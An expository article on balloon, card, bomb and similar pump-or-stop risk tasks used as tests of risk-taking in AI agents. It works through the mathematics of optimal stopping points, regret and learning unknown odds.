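# Balloon and card tasks with a known best stopping point as tests of risk-taking in AI agents

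## What balloon and card tasks are, and why they are given to AI agents

The Balloon Analogue Risk Task and the Columbia Card Task are computer games that psychologists use to measure how much risk a person takes. In both games, the player repeats one action. Each repetition adds a little to a gain but may also end the round with a loss. The player can stop at any time and keep what has built up. Any game with these rules is a pump-or-stop task.

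Researchers now also give these games to AI agents, which are programs that choose a series of actions, such as a language model that answers "pump" or "stop" each turn. Because researchers set the odds and payoffs, they can use simple mathematics to find the stopping point with the highest average payoff. They can then measure how far before or after that point an agent stops.

### The balloon task

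Lejuez, Read and colleagues (2002) introduced the balloon task in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking*. The player sees a small balloon, a pump button and a collect button. Each successful pump inflates the balloon a little and adds 5 cents to a temporary bank. Pressing "collect" moves that money to a permanent bank, where it is safe from later bursts. If the balloon bursts, the player loses the money in the temporary bank. A new balloon appears after each collection or burst.

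Suppose a player plans to pump every balloon 30 times. The first balloon survives all 30 pumps, and the player moves 150 cents into the permanent bank. The second bursts on pump 22, so the player loses the 105 cents from its first 21 pumps but keeps the 150 cents already banked. The player's target, the number of steps they would take if nothing went wrong, was 30 both times, but the recorded counts are 30 and 22. This loss of information is called censoring, and it affects every pump-or-stop task in which a burst cuts the round short.

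A balloon's burst point, B, is the pump on which it bursts. In the most common version, the experimenter draws B from the whole numbers 1 to 128, all equally likely, and hides it from the player. The hazard is the chance that the next pump bursts the balloon if it has survived so far. On pump *i* the hazard equals 1/(128 − *i* + 1), so it is 1/128 on the first pump, 1/99 on the thirtieth, and 1 on the last.

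With each pump, the hazard and the sum at stake rise, while the reward for one more pump stays at 5 cents. *Burst Beliefs* (De Groot, 2020), a review of the task's methodological problems, tabulates the result. Pump 64 puts 315 cents at risk with a hazard of 1 in 65, but still gains a fraction of a cent on average. Pump 65 loses a fraction of a cent on average, and later pumps lose more. A target of 64 therefore has the highest expected value (the average payoff over many repetitions). At that target, half the balloons burst and the average earnings are 160 cents a balloon, against about 115 for a target of 30. A risk-neutral player, who chooses by expected value alone, would aim for 64 every time if they knew the odds.

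The 2002 experiment used 90 balloons in three colours, with maximum sizes of 8, 32 and 128 pumps, and players did not know that the maximum depended on colour. The 128-pump balloon became the popular one because the smaller balloons leave little room for people to differ, and many later studies use 30 balloons of that type. *DAT1 Polymorphism Is Associated with Risk Taking in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task* (Mata, Hau and colleagues, 2012) used this version and paid 1 euro cent a pump. It told players only that a balloon could burst anywhere between the first pump and the point where it filled the screen. Players of the balloon task normally have to learn the chance of a burst this way, from experience alone.

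The balloon task was designed to measure a person's general readiness to take risks. Lejuez and colleagues found that people who pumped the balloon more scored higher on sensation seeking and impulsivity, and reported more risky behaviour involving addiction, health and safety. The task accounted for some of that behaviour even after they controlled for demographics and questionnaire answers.

### The card task

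In the Columbia Card Task, which Bernd Figner and colleagues published in 2009, the player faces 32 face-down cards. Players learn from Columbia University's *Columbia Card Task* instructions how many of the cards are loss cards, how much a gain card adds and how much a loss card takes away, but not where each card is. The player can turn over gain cards until they choose to stop, but the first loss card ends the round and subtracts points from the total. Each round starts from zero.

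In *A Censored Mixture Model for Modeling Risk Taking*, Dijkstra, Tiemeier and colleagues (2020) show one such round. Each gain card added 30 points, and the single loss card subtracted 750. The player turned over ten gain cards for 300 points and then the loss card, so the round ended at 300 − 750 = −450. Unlike a burst balloon, a loss card can leave the player worse off than not playing.

The player can easily track the hazard here by counting the cards that remain. It was 1 in 32 on the first card and 1 in 22 on the eleventh. With these payoffs the best target is six cards, though a seventh does not change the average, so the player in the example had already passed the best stopping point before the loss.

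In the version that Dijkstra and colleagues used, the gain is 10 or 30 points, the loss is 250 or 750, and there are one or three loss cards, which makes eight settings. For a risk-neutral player, the best number of cards to turn over ranges from 23, when the gain is large, the loss is small and there is one loss card, to zero, which is best in four of the eight settings. Because the card task changes gain, loss and probability independently, a researcher can see which of them a player responds to, whereas in the balloon task the hazard and the sum at stake always rise together. UBC Sauder's *Columbia Card Task (CCT)* page describes the aim as assessing risk preferences, use of information and closeness to the optimal solution.

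Figner's team also built two versions of the card task to compare emotional with deliberate choice. In the "hot" version, which uses the step-by-step format, the player decides after every card whether to continue and sees each result immediately. In the "cold" version, which uses the advance format, the player chooses a number of cards before the round begins. The balloon task also has both formats. In its "automatic" variant, which uses the advance format, the player types in a number of pumps and the computer inflates the balloon to that size or until it bursts. The advance format records the number of pumps the player intended, even when the balloon bursts.

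According to Dijkstra and colleagues, Figner's team arranged most rounds of the original card task so that the loss card came last, which let players stop by choice, and added some rounds with an early loss to hide the arrangement. The odds shown on the screen were therefore not the odds players faced. Dijkstra and colleagues instead placed the loss cards at random, and the benchmark calculated from the stated odds fully applies only to the random design.

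### Where people stop

People stop pumping the 128-pump balloon well before 64 pumps, the target that maximises expected earnings. Mata and colleagues tested 322 adults, most of them students in Basel, in a study of a gene that affects dopamine, and reported results separately for two genetic groups. The groups averaged 31.6 and 34.2 pumps. Their adjusted means, which count only balloons that did not burst and are the usual score for people, were 35.7 and 38.9. Standard deviations were about 14, so even a player one standard deviation above the adjusted mean fell short of 64. The groups earned 7.0 and 7.5 euros on average, while always aiming for 64 pumps would have an expected payoff of 9.6 euros.

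De Groot gives a typical range of 26 to 35 for the adjusted mean. That score is biased downwards, because balloons with higher targets are more likely to burst and so be left out of the average. This censoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap between these scores and 64, and De Groot lists several other possible reasons. People may tire of clicking or want to finish early. Another 5 cents may seem trivial once the bank holds 2 euros. Players may also still be learning the odds, and there is some evidence for this, since they come closer to 64 in the last ten balloons than in the earlier ones.

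Players score much higher in a different version of the task. In two studies that De Groot cites, players named their target in advance and saw every balloon's burst point afterwards, including those of balloons they had collected. They averaged 61.9 and 58.5 pumps. These were different people from Mata's, and both the format and the feedback had changed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from each. But the higher averages make it hard to treat the usual score of about 35 as a plain measure of dislike of risk.

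Players in pump-or-stop tasks sometimes stop too late. Dijkstra and colleagues analysed the card game with 4,538 Dutch nine-year-olds, and loss cards ended 68% of the rounds. A player who turned over the best number of cards in each of the eight settings would meet a loss card in fewer than one round in five, so the children were turning over far more cards than expected points would justify. They may have been reckless, or they may have been responding to the payment rule. Each child started with 2 euros, three randomly chosen rounds counted, and nobody had to pay a net loss. A card marked −750 could therefore cost a child much less than 7.50 euros, so maximising expected points was not the best way to earn money.

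### Why a known optimum matters for AI agents

Psychologists can interpret a balloon score without referring to the best stopping point. They compare a person's score with other people's and check whether those who pump more also smoke more or drive faster. Neither method is straightforward for an AI agent, because it has no history of smoking or unsafe sex to check its score against, and it is unclear which other programs, if any, it should be compared with. It can be compared with humans, but the human average is a poor standard, as the jump from about 35 to about 60 pumps suggests.

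Because the best stopping point can be calculated, an agent's risk-taking can be measured without reference to anyone else's behaviour. On the 128-pump balloon, a target of 64 pumps earns the most on average. An agent with a target of 30 is cautious by 34 pumps (30 − 64 = −34), and an agent with a target of 98 is reckless by the same amount (98 − 64 = +34). The sign is essential because the two targets have exactly the same expected payoff, so earnings alone would not reveal the difference. The cautious agent collects small sums often, while the reckless one collects large sums rarely.

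The best stopping point also moves when the experimenter changes the game. If the maximum drops from 128 pumps to 32, the best target falls from 64 to 16. An agent that pumps 30 times in both games stops 34 pumps early in the first and 14 pumps late in the second. Its average number of pumps would be the same in both, which would hide that the agent was ignoring the odds.

An agent can be measurably cautious and still lose very little, because the expected payoff is nearly flat around its peak. A target of 50 pumps gives up less than 5% of the achievable average, while a target of 30 gives up about 28%. This loss in expected payoff is called regret.

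### One stopping point, several causes

The distance from the best stopping point describes an agent's behaviour, but "cautious" in everyday speech also implies a dislike of risk. It is hard to infer that dislike from the behaviour. One example is the agent described earlier, which pumps each 128-pump balloon 30 times and then collects.

The agent may really be risk-averse. In a common model, an agent values a gain of *x* at *x* to the power γ, where γ represents its risk attitude. An agent is risk-neutral if γ is 1, risk-averse if γ is below 1, and risk-seeking if γ is above 1. An agent with γ of about 0.31 that knows the true odds will choose a target of 30.

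The agent may instead be wrong about when balloons burst. A risk-neutral agent that thinks balloons hold at most 60 pumps will also choose 30. Experience may not correct this belief, because the standard task does not reveal when a balloon collected after 30 pumps would have burst. An agent that has seen only a few balloons may also still be learning, and may raise its target later. Telling the agent the odds removes both explanations in principle, but it could still make an arithmetic mistake. The agent may also be pursuing something other than the total in the permanent bank. If its instructions or training penalise bursts or reward finishing quickly, 30 could be an excellent target for its actual objective.

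The same ambiguity arises in clinical work with the balloon task. Saloner, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship of the balloon analog risk task to neurocognitive impairment*, note that patients with brain injuries often pump less than healthy people, and that researchers tend to attribute this to trouble learning from reward rather than to prudence. In their sample of 259 adults, both low and high scores were associated with greater odds of cognitive impairment, but only among people who had both HIV and a history of major depression. Within that group, only low scores were associated with slow processing and weak executive function.

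More detailed analysis of the same choices does not always show how much they reflect risk preference. In *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences*, Tisdall, Frey and colleagues (2020) fitted two standard mathematical models to the balloon choices of 116 people to try to separate risk preference from learning and other processes. The estimates were unreliable, possibly because the players had shown little learning, so the researchers used the average number of pumps instead.

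De Groot reports that some players, often with a scientific or technical background, work out that 64 is the best stopping point and enter it on balloon after balloon, and argues that this reflects cognitive ability rather than a willingness to take risks. A language model that enters 64 every time may instead be recalling the number from its training data, which may include some of the papers that have repeated it since 2002.

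## Computing the best stopping point when the odds are known

During a round of the balloon or card task, an agent that knows the odds learns only that the round has not ended yet, which it could have allowed for before starting. A risk-neutral agent therefore has no reason to change its plan halfway, and its plan is just a target number of pumps or cards. To find the best stopping point, a researcher can calculate the average payoff for each possible target and pick the target with the highest average.

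The best stopping point is the same whether the agent decides step by step or sets its target in advance. Because points from separate rounds add up, the best target for one round is also the best for a whole session. An agent that has to discover the odds faces a harder problem, since each pump also gives it information about later balloons.

### The balloon

Suppose a balloon's burst point B is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to *N*, and each successful pump adds *r* points. The balloon survives *k* pumps if B is higher than *k*, which is true of *N* − *k* of the *N* possible values. An agent with a target of *k* therefore collects *r*·*k* points with probability (*N* − *k*)/*N*, and otherwise gets nothing. Its average payoff is

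V(*k*) = *r*·*k*(*N* − *k*)/*N*.

The target *k* and the remainder *N* − *k* always add up to *N*. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the best target is *N*/2. For the 128-pump balloon, that is 64 pumps, with an expected score of 64 × 64/128 = 32 points at one point a pump. If *N* is odd, the whole numbers on either side of *N*/2 tie.

Small changes to the rules barely change the best target. If the balloon survives pump B and bursts on the next one, 64 and 65 tie for best. The value of a pump, *r*, doesn't change the best target for a risk-neutral agent, because it multiplies the payoff of every target equally. In *Risky decision-making after exposure to a food-choice task in excess weight adolescents*, Moreno-Padilla, Fernández-Serrano and Reyes del Paso (2018) paid 25 cents a pump, five times the original rate, and the best target was still 64.

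The same paper treats the optimal stopping point and the average burst point as one quantity. They are nearly equal for this balloon, at 64 and 64.5, but in general they are different. Suppose half of all balloons burst on pump 41 and the other half on pump 61. The average burst point is 51, but the best target is 40, which earns 40 points every time. A target of 51 bursts half the balloons and earns 25.5 points on average.

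### Deciding one pump at a time

An agent can also reach 64 without comparing whole plans, by asking before each pump whether that pump gains anything on average. Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for a 128-pump balloon that paid 10 points a pump. Before pump *i* the player has 10(*i* − 1) points at stake, and the hazard is 1/(129 − *i*). The average gain from the pump is

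[(128 − *i*) × 10 − 10(*i* − 1)]/(129 − *i*) = (1290 − 20*i*)/(129 − *i*).

The expected gain from another pump turns negative at pump 65, as in De Groot's table. The 23 Beijing students who played the game averaged 29.04 pumps. At around 29 pumps, the expected gain from one more was still about 7 points, compared with the 10 points a pump earns if the balloon doesn't burst.

The one-step rule is to continue while the next step gains on average and to stop as soon as it doesn't. The rule ignores everything after the next step. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of the mathematician Thomas Ferguson's text on optimal stopping, explains when this rule is still the best possible.

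The one-step rule is right to continue when the next step gains on average, because taking that step and then stopping beats stopping now. The agent can go wrong only by stopping under the rule, since a bad step might have led to good ones. The chapter excludes that case with a condition it credits to Chow and Robbins in 1961. A problem is "monotone" if, once the next step is not worth taking, no later step will be either, whatever happens in between. In a monotone problem with a limited number of steps, the one-step rule is optimal.

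The proof works backwards from the end. Pump 128 always bursts the balloon, so an agent that has made 127 pumps should collect. An agent that has made 126 can therefore either collect now or pump once more and then collect. The one-step rule compares these two options, and pump 127 loses on average, so this agent should collect too. The same reasoning applies at 125 pumps, and so on down to 64. At 63 pumps, the next pump gains on average, so the agent should continue. The hazard and the sum at stake both rise with every pump, so the average gain from another pump keeps falling, which makes the balloon monotone.

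The chapter also gives a small example in which the rule fails. The payoff is 1 for stopping now, 0 after one step and 2 after two. An agent that looks only one step ahead stops now and gets 1, when it could have got 2 by continuing for two steps.

The one-step rule can also stop too early in a pump-or-stop task if the hazard falls. For example, a balloon might always survive the first pump, have a 60% chance of bursting on the second, and then be unable to burst until after pump 10. After the first pump, the agent has 1 point. One more pump would leave it with 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points on average, so an agent using the one-step rule collects. Aiming for 10 pumps would earn 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average.

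Psychologists have begun to use games with falling risk. In *Catch and Spawn* (2026), 272 people played versions of a fishing game in which the risk rose, stayed constant or fell. They took more actions when the risk fell, particularly when they knew the odds. When risk falls, the researcher should go back to comparing whole targets. Multiplying the survival chances of the first *k* steps gives the probability of reaching step *k*, and multiplying that by the points collected by then gives the value of the target. This works however the risk changes, as long as a loss wipes out the round's gains and nothing else.

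### How little a near miss costs

If an agent's target misses 64 by *d* pumps, its average payoff on the 128-pump balloon is

(64 + *d*)(64 − *d*)/128 = 32 − *d*²/128.

The regret is therefore *d*²/128 points, whether the agent stops early or late. As a fraction of the best average, this is (*d*/64)². An agent that misses by 10 pumps loses 0.78 points, or 2.4% of the best average. It loses 9.8% if it misses by 20 pumps, and 25% if it misses by 32, which is half the optimum.

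This makes earnings a very poor guide to an agent's target. Targets of 54 and 64 differ by 0.78 points in average earnings per balloon, while a single balloon earns either nothing or the full 54 or 64 points. A researcher comparing average earnings on independently drawn balloons would need more than 11,000 balloons with each target before the expected difference reached twice its standard error.

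Inconsistency also lowers an agent's expected score. If an agent's targets vary from balloon to balloon, its average regret is (*m*² + *s*²)/128 points, where *m* is the distance between its average target and 64, and *s* is the standard deviation of its targets. An agent that averages exactly 64 with a standard deviation of 20 has no leaning towards caution or recklessness, but its average regret is the same as that of an agent that chooses 44 every time.

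Because the curve is so flat near its top, a small penalty per pump can also move the best target a long way. Suppose the agent counts the time or effort of each pump as a loss of a quarter of a point. Going on is then worthwhile only while the average gain from the next pump is above 0.25, which is true up to pump 55. A loss that few players would mention has lowered the best target by nine pumps. In the ordinary game, an agent that stops at 55 gives up only 2% of the points.

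### When the hazard stays the same

In some versions of the task, the balloon has the same chance of surviving every pump. If that chance is *q*, the balloon survives *k* pumps with probability *q*^*k*, and a target of *k* is worth

V(*k*) = *r*·*k*·*q*^*k*.

An agent that has made *k* pumps holds *r*·*k* points. One more pump leaves it with *q*·*r*(*k* + 1) on average, so it should go on while *q*(*k* + 1) is greater than *k*, which means while *k* is below *q*/(1 − *q*). Calculus gives almost the same answer. If *k* could take any value, the expected score would peak at *k* = −1/ln *q*, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a hazard of 10%, *q* is 0.9, so the first formula gives a tie between 9 and 10 pumps, and the second gives about 9.5.

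Pleskac (2004), in *Evaluating Cognitive Sequential Risk-Taking Models*, built a fishing game with both kinds of hazard. A pond contains one blue fish and many red ones, and each cast hooks one fish at random. A red fish earns the player 5 cents, but if the player hooks the blue fish, the trip ends and the player loses everything earned on it. In the "keep" version, caught red fish stay out of the pond, so the hazard rises exactly as it does on the balloon. In the "release" version, the player throws each red fish back, so the hazard stays constant. Players could see how many fish the pond held on "sunny" days but not on "cloudy" ones.

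Pleskac stocked the keep pond with 128 fish and the release pond with 65, so that the best number of casts was about 64 in both. In the release pond, *q* is 64/65, so targets of 64 and 65 casts tie for best, and −1/ln *q* is 64.5. But the two ponds are different gambles, with different average payoffs when each red fish counts as one point.

| Target (casts) | Keep pond: average points | Loss against the best | Release pond: average points | Loss against the best |
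|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 24.0 | 25% | 19.5 | 18% |
| 44 | 28.9 | 9.8% | 22.2 | 6.3% |
| 54 | 31.2 | 2.4% | 23.4 | 1.5% |
| 64 | 32.0 | 0 | 23.7 | 0 |
| 74 | 31.2 | 2.4% | 23.5 | 1.0% |
| 84 | 28.9 | 9.8% | 22.8 | 3.7% |
| 96 | 24.0 | 25% | 21.7 | 8.7% |

The peak in expected earnings is flatter in the release pond than in the keep pond, and it is lopsided. Stopping 32 casts too early in the release pond reduces expected earnings twice as much as stopping 32 casts too late, whereas in the keep pond the two mistakes reduce them equally. An agent that is unsure of its arithmetic would therefore do better to risk making too many casts in the release pond than too few.

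The best player also fails more often in the release pond, where 63% of trips end with the blue fish, compared with half of trips in the keep pond with a target of 64. When a constant hazard is small, the chance of surviving to the best target is close to 37%, so a perfectly risk-neutral agent loses nearly two rounds in three and would probably seem reckless to someone who judged it by its failures.

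A constant-hazard game has no last cast, so the backward argument has no starting point. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* cuts the game off after some large number of casts. If the best average payoff in the shortened game approaches that of the endless game as the cut-off moves further away, the one-step rule is also optimal in the endless game. This condition holds here because survival becomes so unlikely after a few hundred casts that very distant targets have an average payoff close to zero.

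A risk-neutral player reaches the same stopping point whether they plan the whole trip in advance or weigh up each cast. At the end of the session, Pleskac's 71 players picked the description that best matched how they had fished. Of these, 39 chose fixing a number of casts in advance to maximise earnings, and only seven chose weighing the gain from the next cast against the possible loss.

### The card task

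A loss card in the Columbia Card Task subtracts points but leaves what the player has already won in the round, and this changes the calculation. Let *L* be the number of loss cards among the 32, *g* the points for a gain card and ℓ the points that a loss card takes away. After *k* gain cards, 32 − *k* cards are still face down. *L* of them are loss cards and 32 − *k* − *L* are gain cards, and the next card is equally likely to be any of them. The player should turn another card while

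(32 − *k* − *L*)·*g* > *L*·ℓ.

The points already won don't appear in this rule, because the player keeps them whichever card comes up. The only reason to stop is that the gain cards are running out, whereas on the balloon the growing sum in the temporary bank is also a reason. Each turn removes a gain card, so once the inequality fails it can't become true again. This makes the problem monotone, so the one-step rule is optimal.

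With one loss card, a gain of 30 per gain card and a loss of 250, the best number of cards to turn is 23. After 22 gain cards, nine gain cards remain, and 9 × 30 = 270 is more than 250, so the player should turn another. If that is also a gain card, eight remain, and 8 × 30 = 240 is less than 250, so the player should stop.

If a programmer carried over the balloon's rule by mistake, so that the loss card wiped out the round's winnings as well as subtracting 250, the best number of cards to turn would fall from 23 to 12. Turning 23 cards in that game would be badly wrong, and turning 12 in the proper game would be 11 cards too cautious.

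A player who plans to turn over 23 cards will hit the loss card in 23 rounds out of 32, or 72% of the time. This is still the best plan, averaging 252 points against 97 for stopping after five cards. Even the rounds that end on the loss card finish 80 points up on average, because the player has usually won more than 250 by then.

Dijkstra and colleagues used eight settings, and the rule gives the best number of cards for each.

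| Loss cards (*L*) | Gain (*g*) | Loss (ℓ) | Best number of cards | Average points at that number | Chance of meeting a loss card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 250 | 23 | 251.6 | 72% |
| 1 | 30 | 750 | 6 (7 ties) | 19.7 | 19% |
| 1 | 10 | 250 | 6 (7 ties) | 6.6 | 19% |
| 1 | 10 | 750 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 250 | 4 (5 ties) | 8.8 | 34% |
| 3 | 30 | 750 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
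| 3 | 10 | 750 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*The chances of meeting a loss card in the tied settings are for the smaller number.*

Two of the settings share a best number of 6 because only the ratio of the loss to the gain matters, and 750/30 and 250/10 are both 25. The average points differ by a factor of three, though, so the same mistake loses three times as many points in the setting with the larger amounts. With a gain of 30 and a loss of 750, a player who turns 13 cards averages zero points instead of the 19.7 available at the best number. Beyond 13 cards the average is negative, which can't happen in the balloon task.

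In the four settings where the best number of cards to turn is zero, turning the first card loses between 14 and 61 points on average. An agent that leaves every card face down may have calculated correctly, or it may avoid losses so strongly that it would never turn a card at any odds. Because no agent can turn fewer than zero cards, these settings can reveal recklessness but not over-caution.

The other settings also leave unequal room for the two kinds of error. Where the best number is 4 or 6, an agent can be too cautious by at most 4 or 6 cards, but too reckless by more than 20. An agent that made errors at random would therefore lean towards recklessness on average across the eight settings. Only the setting with a best number of 23 leaves plenty of room for errors of caution.

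A researcher can choose other payoffs to leave equal room for stopping too early and too late. With one loss card, a gain of 10 per card and a loss of 155, the best number of cards to turn is 16, halfway through the deck. After 15 gain cards, 16 remain, and their total of 160 is just above 155, so the player should turn one more. If that is also a gain card, the remaining total falls to 150, and the player should stop.

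### Boxes, switches and dice

Several other games have the same mathematics as the balloon. One is the Bomb Risk Elicitation Task, which Crosetto and Filippin (2013) introduced in *The “bomb” risk elicitation task* as a measure of risk attitudes. The player decides how many of 100 boxes to collect, knowing that one contains a bomb. Each box adds the same amount, but the player earns nothing if the bomb is among those collected. Collecting *k* boxes earns, on average, the pay for *k*(100 − *k*)/100 boxes, so the best number is 50, which earns the pay for 25. The design avoids censoring because the player's full choice is recorded even if the bomb is among the boxes collected.

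People come much closer to the optimum on the bomb task than they usually do on the balloon task. *The Bomb Risk Elicitation Task*, a set of slides by Crosetto and Filippin, reports an average of 46.5 boxes in a version that recorded choices during the collection. About 51% of players chose fewer than the optimal 50 boxes, 14% chose exactly 50, and 35% chose more. The average player was therefore slightly cautious, but choosing 46 boxes gives an average payoff less than 1% below the maximum. Players are told the odds in the bomb task but not in the usual balloon task, which may explain part of the difference, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

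Paul Slovic's 1966 switch task, which Pleskac cites as a similar game, is a smaller version with ten switches. Nine of them add a reward, and one wipes out everything won. Aiming for *k* switches earns an average of *k*(10 − *k*)/10 rewards, which is highest at 2.5 when *k* is 5. Because there are so few switches, stopping at 4 or 6 lowers the average by 4%, while stopping one pump away from 64 on the balloon lowers it by about 0.02%.

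The dice game Pig is closer to the constant-hazard balloon. On each turn, the player rolls a die as often as they like and adds up the results, but a roll of 1 ends the turn and wipes out that turn's total. The hazard is always 1/6, while the gain from a safe roll varies from 2 to 6.

Mathematicians call this structure the burglar's problem. In *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1*, also from Ferguson's text, a burglar collects a random amount from each burglary, has the same chance of being caught each time, and loses his whole fortune if caught. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping* (2017) notes that the theory of monotone stopping is well known to solve this problem. A burglar who has a fortune *F*, escapes with probability *q* and takes *m* on average from a successful burglary should carry on while *q*(*F* + *m*) exceeds *F*, that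 is, until *F* reaches *q*·*m*/(1 − *q*).

In Pig, *q* is 5/6 and the average safe roll is 4, so the player should hold at (5/6 × 4)/(1/6) = 20 points. At exactly 20, another roll leaves the average turn score unchanged. Because the gains vary, the best plan sets a target total rather than a fixed number of rolls. Reaching 20 may take four rolls or ten.

Holding at 20 maximises the average score from a turn, but the usual aim in Pig is to reach 100 points before the opponent. Suppose a player has 70 points banked and 20 more in the current turn, and the opponent is on 98. The opponent will win on the next turn unless the first roll is a 1, so holding gives the player less than a 1 in 6 chance of winning. Rolling for the last 10 points gives a much better chance. Rolling past 20 in this position is therefore not evidence that the player likes risk.

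## The best policy when the agent must learn the odds

A target of 64 pumps is best for a player who knows that the balloon holds at most 128. In the usual balloon task, nobody tells the player that maximum. *Adaptations of the balloon analog risk task for neuroimaging settings* (2023), a systematic review, found that experimenters mostly kept the odds hidden. In three of the studies it covers, players knew the maximum number of pumps. Four studies told players the chance of winning, and one told them that 64 pumps was the best number overall.

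An uninformed player must start from a prior, a guess that assigns a probability to each possible maximum *N* before any evidence comes in. The best target for the first balloon depends entirely on this prior, and later targets also depend on the results of earlier balloons. A risk-neutral player who is sure that balloons hold 40 pumps should start with a target of 20, even if *N* turns out to be 128.

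### What each balloon teaches

A burst shows the player exactly where that balloon's burst point was. A collected balloon shows only that the burst point was higher than the number of pumps made. Pleskac gives the rule for turning these outcomes into beliefs about *N*, for a player who assumes that all burst points from 1 to *N* are equally likely:

- After collecting at *c* pumps, multiply the probability of each possible *N* by (*N* − *c*)/*N*, which is the chance that a balloon of that type survives *c* pumps. Rule out any *N* that is not above *c*.
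- After a burst, multiply the probability of each possible *N* by 1/*N*. Rule out any *N* smaller than the pump that burst the balloon.
- Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

A cautious player learns slowly under this rule. Suppose a player thinks that *N* is equally likely to be 60 or 128. If the player collects every balloon at 30 pumps and none bursts, the player will be 95% sure that *N* is 128 after seven balloons. A player who collects at 10 pumps needs 30 balloons without a burst to be equally sure, and a session often has only 30 balloons. A single balloon that survives 60 pumps would prove that *N* is 128.

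Players who do not use the rule can make larger errors. A player who always aims for 30 pumps sees only bursts at or before pump 30, which come at 15.5 pumps on average. If the player takes that average as typical and forgets the balloons that survived, 30 pumps will look dangerous. Steiner (2021), in *Establishing Construct Validity*, warns that players may underestimate the maximum for similar reasons unless they use many balloons just to explore. He adds that people with different appetites for risk may then behave alike.

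### A balloon that holds 8 or 32 pumps

Two of the balloon types in the original 2002 experiment held at most 8 and 32 pumps. Suppose an agent gets a single balloon of a new colour and knows it is equally likely to be either type. Each pump is worth one point.

For a target of *k* pumps, the agent averages the chance of survival over the two types and multiplies by *k*. Up to 8 pumps, the expected score is

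V(*k*) = *k* × [½ × (8 − *k*)/8 + ½ × (32 − *k*)/32].

Beyond 8 pumps, the first term is zero because no balloon of the smaller type survives. The score rises to 3.19 points at a target of 6 pumps, falls to 3.0 at 8, and then rises to a maximum of 4.0 at 16.

The second peak exists because the hazard drops sharply after pump 8. The chance of a burst on pump 8 is 17%, because the balloon may still be the small type. If it survives, it must be the large type, and the hazard on pump 9 is only 1 in 24, or about 4%. The one-step rule stops at 6 pumps because pump 7 loses slightly on average. An agent that follows this rule gives up a fifth of the available points.

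A risk-neutral agent should set a target of 16 here, although the plan looks reckless. The agent loses everything on three balloons out of four, including every balloon of the small type.

The outcome of this balloon also changes the best target for the next one of the same colour. If the agent collects after 4 pumps, the small type had a 4/8 chance of surviving that long and the large type a 28/32 chance, so the probability that *N* is 32 rises from 0.5 to 0.875/(0.5 + 0.875) = 0.64. If the balloon bursts on pump 3, the small type had a 1/8 chance of bursting then and the large type a 1/32 chance, so the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.20.

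| Outcome of the first balloon | Probability that *N* = 32 | Best target if one balloon is left | Average points at that target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet played | 0.50 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Collected after 4 pumps | 0.64 | 16 | 5.1 |
| Collected after 6 pumps | 0.76 | 16 | 6.1 |
| Burst on any pump from 1 to 8 | 0.20 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Survived 8 pumps | 1 | 16 | 8.0 |

A burst on pump 8 lowers the probability that the balloon is the large type by as much as a burst on pump 1 does, because each type is as likely to burst on pump 8 as on pump 1. If the balloon bursts on pump 20, the agent loses 19 points, but the burst proves that the balloon is the large type, so the agent should then aim for more pumps than it did at the start.

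In this example, an agent that drops from 16 pumps to 5 after one early burst has updated its belief correctly. Its attitude to risk has not changed, although the drop could easily look like fear.

### Planning over the whole session

With several balloons left, a target affects both the points from the current balloon and what the agent will know on later ones. The standard way to handle this is to treat the agent's belief as part of its situation, along with the number of balloons left. Let W(*m*, *b*) be the best average total from *m* remaining balloons when the agent's belief is *b*. Then

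W(*m*, *b*) = the maximum over *k* of { P(B > *k*) × [*k* + W(*m* − 1, *b* after collecting at *k*)] + the sum over *i* from 1 to *k* of P(B = *i*) × W(*m* − 1, *b* after a burst on pump *i*) }.

With no balloons left, W is zero, so a researcher can start with the last balloon and find the best target for each possible belief, as in the table above. The values of those targets then go into the calculation for the second-to-last balloon, and so on back to the first. The agent still needs only one target per balloon, as it does when the odds are known.

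The calculation can justify pumps that look like mistakes on a single balloon. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.3 that *N* is 32. With one balloon to play, its best target is 5, which averages 2.58 points, while a target of 16 averages 2.40. With two balloons the order reverses:

| Target on the first balloon | Average points on the first balloon | Average points on the second balloon | Total |
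|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.58 | 3.06 | 5.64 |
| 16 | 2.40 | 3.46 | 5.86 |

Aiming for 16 pumps loses 0.18 points on the first balloon but gains 0.40 on the second, because the agent knows a balloon's type for certain once it survives 8 pumps. This gain is the value of information, and it grows with the length of the session. An agent that knew the type of each colour would average 3.8 points a balloon, against 2.58 for one that never learned. With 29 balloons to come, that difference is worth some early losses.

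An agent cannot use what it learns from the last balloon, so a good learner may set high targets early to explore and lower them later. A falling target therefore does not by itself show that the agent has become more cautious. If the experimenter reveals every burst point, including those of collected balloons, the agent learns the same amount whatever its target. It then has no reason to explore and should choose the best target for each balloon as if it were the last.

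A learner's regret on a balloon is the value of the best target minus the value of the target it chose, both calculated from the belief its own history supports. Two agents playing the same sequence of balloons can have different best targets, because one may have collected before a burst that the other saw.

When *N* has only two possible values, the agent's belief is a single probability, and a computer can solve a 30-balloon session almost instantly. When *N* could be any number up to several hundred, there are far too many possible histories to list, but a researcher can approximate the best policy, for example by planning only a few balloons ahead. Even the simplest approximation, which treats every balloon as the last, is a fairer standard for an uninformed agent than 64 pumps.

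### Where the prior comes from

The best policy depends on the agent's prior, which the experimenter doesn't supply in the usual task. Any target number of pumps is optimal under some prior. We therefore can't infer an agent's attitude to risk from one choice on one balloon unless something else limits what the agent could reasonably have believed.

Pleskac described a player's prior with a bell-like curve over possible values of *N*. The curve's average is the player's best guess, and its spread shows how unsure the player is. But this assumes that the player knows the general shape of the odds and is unsure only of *N*. Players might instead think that every pump carries the same risk, and Pleskac also modelled that belief.

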